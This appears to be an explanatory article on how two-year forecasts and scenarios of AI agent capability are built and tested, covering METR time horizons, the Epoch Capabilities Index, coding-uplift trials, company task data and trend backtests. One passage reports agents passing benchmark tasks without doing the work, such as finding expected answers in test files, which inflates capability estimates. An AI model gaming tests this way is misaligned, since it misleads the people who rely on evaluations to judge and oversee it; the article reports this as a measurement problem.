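# Forecasting AI agent capability two years ahead: how scenarios are built and how reliable they have been

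## What a two-year capability scenario is

A two-year capability scenario is a dated account of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do over roughly the next 24 months and what will cause those advances. It usually covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps on their own. For example, an agent might write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. Government departments use these scenarios to test their policies, and researchers write them to make their forecasts about the technology detailed enough to check.

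Many of these accounts rely on the time horizon, which the Berkeley research group METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) introduced in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled programmer two working days. The example below uses an imaginary agent with that time horizon in December 2026.

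### Forecast, projection and scenario

People often use "scenario", "projection" and "forecast" interchangeably. Climate scientists had to separate them because climate results depend on how much people will emit, which no physical model can settle. *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, a chapter from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, and adds that it is not a forecast. A projection works out what follows from assumptions that "may or may not be realised" (IPCC, 2018). It becomes a forecast when its author calls it "most likely". The IPCC's newer glossary, reprinted in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, describes a forecast as an estimate of the actual course of events, usually with probabilities.

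Here is one sentence of each kind about the 16-hour agent, with invented numbers:

- Projection: if the time horizon goes on doubling every four months, the agent's successors will reach about 1,000 hours in December 2028.
- Forecast: there is a 50% chance that the best agent's time horizon exceeds 400 hours in December 2028, and a 10% chance that it exceeds 2,000.
- Scenario: during 2027 the company puts its agents to work on its own research code and the next model arrives early; in spring 2028 a power shortage delays the new data centre; by December the best agent handles 600-hour projects, but people still choose them.

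A critic has to challenge each of these differently. The projection is faulty only if its arithmetic is wrong, because a slower trend would just mean that its assumption failed. Anyone can score the forecast in December 2028. The scenario carries no probability, so before then a critic should ask whether each event would cause the next.

Much work on AI falls between these types. The IPCC chapter reports an argument that scenarios with probabilities attached need their own name, as something between a scenario and a forecast. Other work makes conditional forecasts, which hold only if a stated assumption holds. For example, the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes dates for AI milestones, says in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its dates now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who expects governments to slow AI down would therefore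 expect later dates, even if they accept the rest of the group's reasoning.

### Drivers, brakes, environment and interactions

Unlike a line on a chart, a scenario specifies causes. The IPCC's 2014 glossary, as quoted on the openmod wiki, describes a scenario as based on assumptions about "key driving forces" and the relationships between them.

A driver is an input whose growth raises capability. For the coding agent, the main drivers are training compute (the computing power used to train a model) and better algorithms. If the company has four times as many chips and a training method that gets more out of each, the agent's successor will handle longer tasks.

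A brake is a limit that holds capability growth below what the drivers alone would produce. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lists chip production, investment, recruiting and energy as limits that could slow the trend. For example, a company might have the money for a second data centre but be unable to get a grid connection before 2029.

The environment consists of laws, politics, markets and accidents, which change drivers or brakes from outside. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, it reduced the compute that Chinese developers could buy but didn't change their algorithms. The timing of such events is hard to predict. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an otherwise good forecast from 2021 had put the restriction in mid-2024.

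An interaction is the effect of one driver, brake or outside event on the strength or likelihood of another. For example, if the agent becomes good enough to write most of the code for the company's experiments, researchers can try more ideas and algorithms improve faster. But more experiments need more chips, so a compute shortage that hardly mattered when people wrote the code more slowly starts to limit the whole project. The AI Futures Project includes this effect in its simulation, where further gains in coding help less and less once experiments have to wait for compute. An outside event can also be part of the chain, for example if a more capable agent causes a worse accident and legislators respond by restricting training.

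The most important interaction is a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. In November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thinks AI's own work on AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

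### Growth, ranges and scores

METR's chart of time horizons has a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios rather than equal amounts, so the step from one hour to two is as long as the step from ten to twenty. A straight line on the chart therefore means exponential growth, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The chart would be unreadable with an ordinary axis because the time horizons differ so much. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, of February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. If an ordinary axis placed Opus 4.6 one metre above zero, GPT-4 would be less than six millimetres above it.

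The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. With a starting horizon H₀ and a doubling time d, the horizon after a time t is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

and two measurements are enough to work out d. From 4 minutes to 12 hours is a factor of 180, or about 7.5 doublings. They took 35 months, which gives 4.7 months each. The result is less solid than it looks, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The low end would make the doubling time 5.6 months and the high end 3.5. Analysts fit a line through many models, which dampens the error in any single one, but the newest models are the ones that show whether the trend has sped up, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November, report that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

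A forecast of a quantity or a date needs a range as well as a central value. The median is the value the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain the outcome 80% of the time, leaving a 10% chance on each side. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast when AI would reach Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His median was mid-2032, his 10th percentile mid-2027 and his 90th percentile 2085. Because this range extends five years before the median and more than fifty years after it, giving 2032 with an equal margin on each side would badly misrepresent his view.

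Forecasts of time horizons are also lopsided when measured in hours, but they are nearly symmetric on a logarithmic scale. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median as 24 hours, her 20th percentile as about 15 hours and her 80th as about 40. The median is 1.6 times the 20th percentile, and the 80th percentile is about 1.7 times the median. When she wrote the piece in early March, METR had already estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and she thought her software forecasts looked "much too conservative".

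To grade probabilities once the outcome is known, forecasters use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and somebody who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Take a real case from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests). AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Their scores are (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835, both close to the worst possible. Had no system reached gold, the same answers would have earned 0.0005 and 0.007.

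A score on one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a probability of 2.3% happen about once in 43 times, so analysts average over many questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists an average of 0.111 for the superforecaster median and 0.108 for an AI system, on two sets of questions whose answers were already known. Squaring the error also rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes an event has probability q but states probability p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q.

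### Four forms of scenario work

The single dated story is the best-known form, mainly because of *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. It follows one chain of events in which coding agents begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027. Such a story shows how something could happen, in what order and through whose decisions, so sceptical readers can identify the exact step they doubt. It is less useful for judging how likely the outcome is. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%, so each added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. Kokotajlo and Lifland presented *AI 2027* as "highly uncertain", and Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal year (the most likely one), although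 his median had already slipped to 2028. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

A scenario exercise can also describe several contrasting futures instead of a single path. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The futures differ in the outcomes of six critical uncertainties, which are important factors whose direction is unknown. A department can check whether a plan, such as one for retraining workers, would work in all five. The report leaves out any response by the British government because users are supposed to test those responses themselves. It also intentionally gives no estimate of how likely each future is, so it doesn't help a department with money for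 only one plan choose which future to prepare for.

The third form, simulation, replaces the narrative with equations. The AI Futures Model links compute, research labour and AI's contribution to research, and runs many times with different values for the uncertain quantities (a Monte Carlo simulation). The spread of results becomes a probability distribution for milestones such as the Automated Coder. Simulations are most useful for showing how much one assumption matters. When Kokotajlo replaced a time horizon that grows ever faster with one that doubles at a constant pace, and kept his other settings the same, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. With the recent doubling time of about four months, constant growth gave 2030. The results depend on the inputs, and the project acknowledges that only some of these come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland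 set his own median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model.

Panels of forecasters estimate how likely a specific event is by a specific date, and their answers also show how much informed people disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. A panel's median doesn't come with an explicit model behind it, so readers can't change one assumption and see how the forecast would change. Answers also depend on how a question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047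 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the first would seem to make the second possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of surveys. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers directed and checked it.

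### Why two years

Two years is short enough that computing power, one driver of AI capability, is partly visible in advance. A company has to order chips, secure power and start construction long before it can train a model in a new data centre, so decisions that companies have already made determine much of the computing power of 2028. Sarma and colleagues put the AI infrastructure spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year, a figure based on plans for 2025. They also warn that firms may spend out of fear of a competitor rather than from a considered view of what AI will do, and orders can still fall through. In most runs of the AI Futures Model, the majority of progress comes from software, which can't be forecast from advance orders in the same way.

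The same two years are difficult to forecast because they are long enough for the trend to double several times. Sarma and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and note signs of acceleration since. The table applies four doubling times to the 16-hour agent.

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64 hours | 256 hours | 4,096 hours |
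| 4 months | 45 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| 5 months | 37 hours | 84 hours | 446 hours |
| 7 months | 29 hours | 53 hours | 172 hours |

After six months, the fastest and slowest rows differ by a factor of about 2, which is less than the uncertainty in METR's measurement of Opus 4.6. After two years they differ by a factor of 24. The agent in the slowest row can do a month of skilled work, while the agent in the fastest can do about two years' worth. Even a forecaster who estimates a doubling time of five months when it is actually four will be off by a factor of 2.3 after two years.

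Extrapolation alone can't support forecasts much further ahead. Ten years at a doubling time of four months means 30 doublings, a billionfold increase, so a forecast that long has to address where growth stops. The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted so far. METR's series starts in 2019, so the rule allows an extrapolation of several years. The faster growth began only in 2024, so the rule would extend it to about 2029, not far past the end of a two-year scenario written now.

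The two-year window is also close to when some forecasters expect the feedback loop to become strong. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. A two-year scenario starting in December 2025 would end well before the earlier estimate of late 2029, but one starting in December 2026 would include the revised date.

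## Choosing what to measure and fixing the starting point

A forecaster projecting AI capability to December 2028 first has to choose a quantity and establish its value today. The quantity needs room to keep rising for two years, and someone must keep measuring it the same way. Forecasters use scores on single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The choice of measure can greatly change the starting point. In late 2026, estimates of the task length that leading agents could handle with 80% success ranged from about 16 minutes, based on records of real work at OpenAI, to about nine hours, based on benchmark scores.

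### Single benchmarks

Benchmarks give precise scores at little cost, but they soon become saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests knowledge of subjects from genetics to international law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, a gain of about 14 points a year. Two more years at that rate would have brought the score to about 115%, which is impossible. As Lee notes, the best models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and they can't go much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

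Researchers then write a harder test, but nobody can say how many points on it equal one point on the old test. When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%, and by April 2026 the leader had reached 44.7%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this makes long forecasts unworkable, because tests come and go too quickly to draw a long trend line through their scores, and when the piece appeared nobody had yet built tests hard enough for the models of 2027.

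### How METR measures a time horizon

METR puts easy and hard tasks on one scale according to how long each takes a person. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) describes the original collection as three sets of software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. The shortest are single steps in a programmer's work, and the longest include problems in machine-learning research.

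METR pays skilled programmers to do the tasks and records their times. For example, speeding up a trading simulator by rewriting part of it for graphics chips took about eight hours. The programmers know the field but not the project. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours, so somebody who already knew the code might need much less time.

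METR then runs a model on the tasks and records how often it succeeds at each. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to success against the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H₅₀)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human the time t, H₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals H₅₀, the formula gives exactly one half. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 0.8.

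The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two values imply a β of about 0.58, which fixes the rest of the curve. On that curve, Opus 4.5 completes a third of the tasks that take a person 16 hours and fails at about one in fifteen three-minute tasks.

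Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a chart based on 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. The curve for Opus 4.5 supports his objection, with a 95% horizon of about two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, although such extreme values depend heavily on the curve's assumed shape. A 50% success rate may be enough for a company whose staff check every result, but a company that leaves agents unsupervised needs a far higher one. Forecasters should choose the success rate that fits the use in question and keep it fixed.

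### Where the time horizon breaks down

The estimates depend on few tasks. In 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite fell in that range. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but by April the best model could solve some of the hardest ones, which take people about 30 hours. Once a model can do that, few tasks remain to show where its success rate drops, so the upper end of the estimate becomes almost arbitrary. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed Claude Opus 4.6's result from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

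Longer tasks would fix this, but METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Also, few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it.

Cheating causes a separate problem. An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for instance by finding the expected answer in the test files. METR's estimate of the time horizon is higher if it counts such runs as successes than if it counts them as failures. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, which amounts to 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The suite's hardest tasks in April were 30-hour tasks, so the two higher values come from extending the curve well past the data.

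Even a precise estimate would apply only to tasks like METR's. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score them all, none involves other agents, and few have limited resources or penalties for mistakes. He also argues that METR based its human completion times on a small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. METR has scored its longer tasks for messiness on a scale from 0 to 16. They averaged 3.2 and none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models improved at similar rates on METR's tidier and messier tasks, but none of the tasks was very messy, so we can't infer from this how models would do on a research paper. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

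METR has since tried a measure in dollars, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human get the same improvement for the same money. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 in wages. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and got horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure gives partial credit and counts the cost of experiments, which matters for AI research, but so far it has been applied to only one contest and relies on a very uncertain estimate of human costs.

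### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI reduces the dependence on any one test by combining many. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes it, models a benchmark score as depending on how far a model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise. Nobody can observe C or D directly, so a statistical fit finds the values for all models and benchmarks together that best reproduce the known scores. Most models have scores on only some benchmarks, but the fit can compare a model scored only on an old benchmark with one scored only on a new benchmark if other models have scores on both.

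Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a new one 150, both with a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 would score 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one, and a model at 155 would score 97% and 62%. The new test still shows a large difference between the models when the old one is nearly saturated, so the index can keep rising as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks. Its zero point and unit are conventions, as with degrees Celsius, so a model at 150 isn't twice as capable as one at 75.

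Because an ECI point has no everyday meaning, analysts often convert the index into time horizons. Ramez Naam's November 2026 critique, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a gain of 30 points multiplies the horizon by 64, but if a doubling takes six points, the same gain multiplies it by only 32. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index (AECI) to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Any error in the index or the conversion would affect his estimate.

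The companies' versions of the index also differ from Epoch's. OpenAI's shows progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's shows 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Forecasters who mix the two could mistake a change of index for faster progress. Combining benchmarks also doesn't remove a bias that they share. When METR reviewed Anthropic's progress, it warned that the company's index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

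### Coding uplift

Uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up a person's work, is a more relevant measure for scenarios in which better AI speeds up AI research. METR measured it between February and June 2025 in a trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. The tasks done with AI took 19% longer.

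In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The table gives the results that METR (2026) published in February, with the change in task time also converted into uplift.

| Developers | Trial | Change in task time | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
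| Ten from the original group | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals in the later trial include zero, so its raw results are compatible with no effect. METR also considers them unreliable because the developers who benefit most from AI were the least willing to take part. Some refused to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction. Participants who ran several agents at once struggled to report how long each task had taken.

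METR thinks these effects probably make its estimates too low, and that developers in early 2026 were getting more help from AI than a year before. It calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the change, so a forecaster shouldn't extend a line from 0.84 through 1.22 to 2028. Trials of this kind become more important as the tools improve, but also less accurate, because it gets harder to find people who will work without AI.

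Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but rely on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated speed-ups of up to 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. That shows how much they value the agents, but a forecaster can't work out from it how much faster the research moves.

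### Revenue and spending

Revenue has no ceiling, and customers have an incentive not to pay for tools that fail them. But it also changes with prices, sales contracts and the number of customers, none of which makes a model more capable. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily AI use rose from a little over $600 at list prices in mid-August 2026 to $2,400 by October, but few people would conclude that the agents had become four times as capable in two months. Revenue is the right measure for a scenario about investment or adoption. It works better as a check on a scenario about what agents can do, because flat sales would cast doubt on a forecast of agents that can replace whole teams.

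### What agents achieve in real work

OpenAI has published something closer to a direct measurement. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), it used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a human and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

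The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by kind of work, at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% for those that involved writing code to run and serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

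These differences make the averages hard to interpret. If researchers delegated equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, the overall rate would be 52%. If they switched to four monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, it would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could also hide progress if researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved.

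Google published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model, though for only one period. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that some components of AI research at the company are becoming automated, that humans remain involved, and that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration". Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* quotes unnamed insiders who said Gemini 4 did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it. Google disputed that the model was underperforming, and another employee denied that it struggled with messy coding tasks. Because these accounts conflict, the internal task data are better evidence than either side's impressions.

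Naam used the companies' data to estimate 80% time horizons for real work. He got about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates from the ECI were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. Naam concludes that benchmark-based charts badly overstate what agents can do today and how fast they are improving.

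### Whether the gap changes the forecast

Part of the gap comes from timing different people on different tasks. METR times newcomers to a project, whereas a company's researchers know their own code. Naam reports that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's programmers. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own researchers, a job that takes them ten minutes could count as more than an hour and a half by METR's measure. That would explain a factor of ten. Messier tasks and unclear instructions could plausibly account for the remaining factor of about three. Both measurements can then be right, but a forecaster would need OpenAI's to know what its researchers can safely hand over.

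A constant gap also leaves the growth rate intact. If benchmark horizons double every four months and real ones are always 33 times shorter, the real ones double every four months too and simply arrive later. Because 33 is about 2⁵, the delay is five doublings:

log₂(33) × 4 months ≈ 5.04 × 4 ≈ 20 months

Over two years, six doublings turn nine hours into about 560 hours, or more than three months of full-time work, and 16 minutes into 17 hours. A scenario that starts from the benchmark figure but describes real research would place events 20 months too early, even with a perfect estimate of the growth rate.

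Naam says the gap is widening, which would make the delay grow as well. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon for real work grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Placing the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale) and drawing METR's type of curve through them gives these horizons:

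| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the time horizon for real work roughly kept pace with the benchmark horizon, which doubled about every four months on Naam's conversion of the ECI. At 80%, growth was much slower, as Naam claims. But neither group of tasks had a success rate close to 80%, so the 80% horizons in the lower row come from extending the curve to much shorter tasks. If the October success rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and the doubling time less than eight months. A change in which tasks researchers delegate could easily cause a difference of that size.

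The evidence for a large gap is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is growing. Whether it is growing makes a large difference by 2028. An 80% horizon of 16 minutes would reach 17 hours in two years at the benchmark's pace, but only about 40 minutes if it doubled every 19 months. Publishing monthly success rates for tasks of a few minutes, sorted by type of work, would do more to settle whether the gap is growing than adding another long task to the benchmark.

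### Writing a question that can be settled

A forecast needs resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether it came true. Milestones described in ordinary language are often too vague for this. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A sceptic could reply that agents working alone still failed at most tasks of four to eight hours. Both claims can be true because the definition doesn't include a success rate or a limit on how much direction people may give.

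FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, had the same difficulty with a milestone that required an "autonomous" system. It attributed its 43% estimate to "deep ambiguity" over whether a particular announcement met the requirements. Such a probability combines uncertainty about AI with uncertainty about how a judge will interpret the word "autonomous".

"Will agents be able to do months of research by the end of 2028?" has the same fault. A version that someone could settle might read:

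*By 31 December 2028, will METR have published an 80% time horizon of at least 100 hours for any AI model, counting runs with cheating as failures? METR's central estimate decides. If METR has revised an estimate, the latest version counts. If METR publishes no new time horizons in the second half of 2028, the question is void.*

The rule on cheating prevents a repeat of GPT-5.6 Sol's three answers, and the rule on revisions covers changes to the task suite like the one in January 2026. The 100-hour threshold is still a problem, because METR can't measure that length well without much longer tasks. A forecaster who doubts that METR will build them should choose a lower threshold or add a fallback, such as a stated ECI score. The answer also depends on what METR will have published, so it could be no even if a company has a capable enough model in December 2028.

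A companion question about real work could be whether OpenAI will report, for any month before 2029, that its agents completed at least 80% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own. The rate in October 2026 was 35%. OpenAI changed its method between September and November, so the question needs a rule for further changes. The company would also be evaluating its own product. A forecaster who gives the METR question 70% and the OpenAI question 20% shows, in a form others can check, how much more progress they expect on benchmarks than in real work.

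## Extrapolating the trend

The simplest two-year forecast assumes that a measure will keep growing as it has so far. If its doubling time stays constant, the measure grows over two years by a factor of 2^(730 / doubling time in days). The hard part is choosing the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three estimates for the 50% time horizon, each using data that go back to a different date. The table applies them to the hypothetical 16-hour agent of December 2026.

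| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | 210 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 760 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 300 times | 4,700 hours |

### Long and short fitting windows

A long window contains more models, so one odd measurement has less effect on the line. It also covers several changes in how companies build AI, so a temporary boost from one new technique is less likely to dominate the result. Short windows contain few models, so their estimates are less certain. For example, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which means growth of between 23 and 113 times over two years.

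The argument for a short window is that older models may be a poor guide to current progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI calculates that the record ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If the acceleration is permanent, a forecaster should give little weight to models from 2019.

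*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's new figures, predicts that growth in AI agents' capability will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A company that devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without buying more chips. Once the share reaches half, a tenfold increase would require more total compute, so reinforcement learning can then grow only about as fast as the total.

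The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models hadn't changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. Over two years, the change in tasks alone raises projected growth from 21 times to 48 times. The newest models' results also depend largely on tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of these 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

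In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their estimates of the current doubling time for the AI Futures Project's model. Kokotajlo cut his from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, partly because of METR's new suite and partly because the latest models had stayed on the fast trend. The new estimates, about 122 and 137 days, fall on either side of METR's fit since 2023. The revision raised projected two-year growth from 21 times to 64 times for Kokotajlo and 40 times for Lifland.

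### A one-year backtest

A backtest applies a method to the past and compares its prediction with what happened. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of 60 minutes, on 24 February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. Starting from 60 minutes, the three rates predict these horizons for Opus 4.6:

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 204 minutes (3.4 hours) |
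| 131 days | 374 minutes (6.2 hours) |
| 89 days | 888 minutes (14.8 hours) |

METR's estimate is about 12 hours, or 720 minutes, so the fastest rate gave the closest forecast. The slowest rate gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of 3.5.

Part of the remaining error comes from a correction METR made to its statistical method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but Sonnet's 60-minute estimate and all three doubling times date from January. METR's uncorrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, almost exactly what the 89-day doubling time predicts.

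This comparison was unfair, however, because METR fitted the two faster rates in January 2026, when it already had results for models released during most of the test year. A fairer test leaves out everything after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A line from GPT-4 (3.5 minutes in March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a doubling time of 174 days and predicts about four hours for Opus 4.6, a third of the measured value. METR's original report said that growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, though according to *METR Time Horizons* only six data points supported this. A forecaster who used those faster rates would have predicted between 4.8 and 13.8 hours, a range that includes the measured value.

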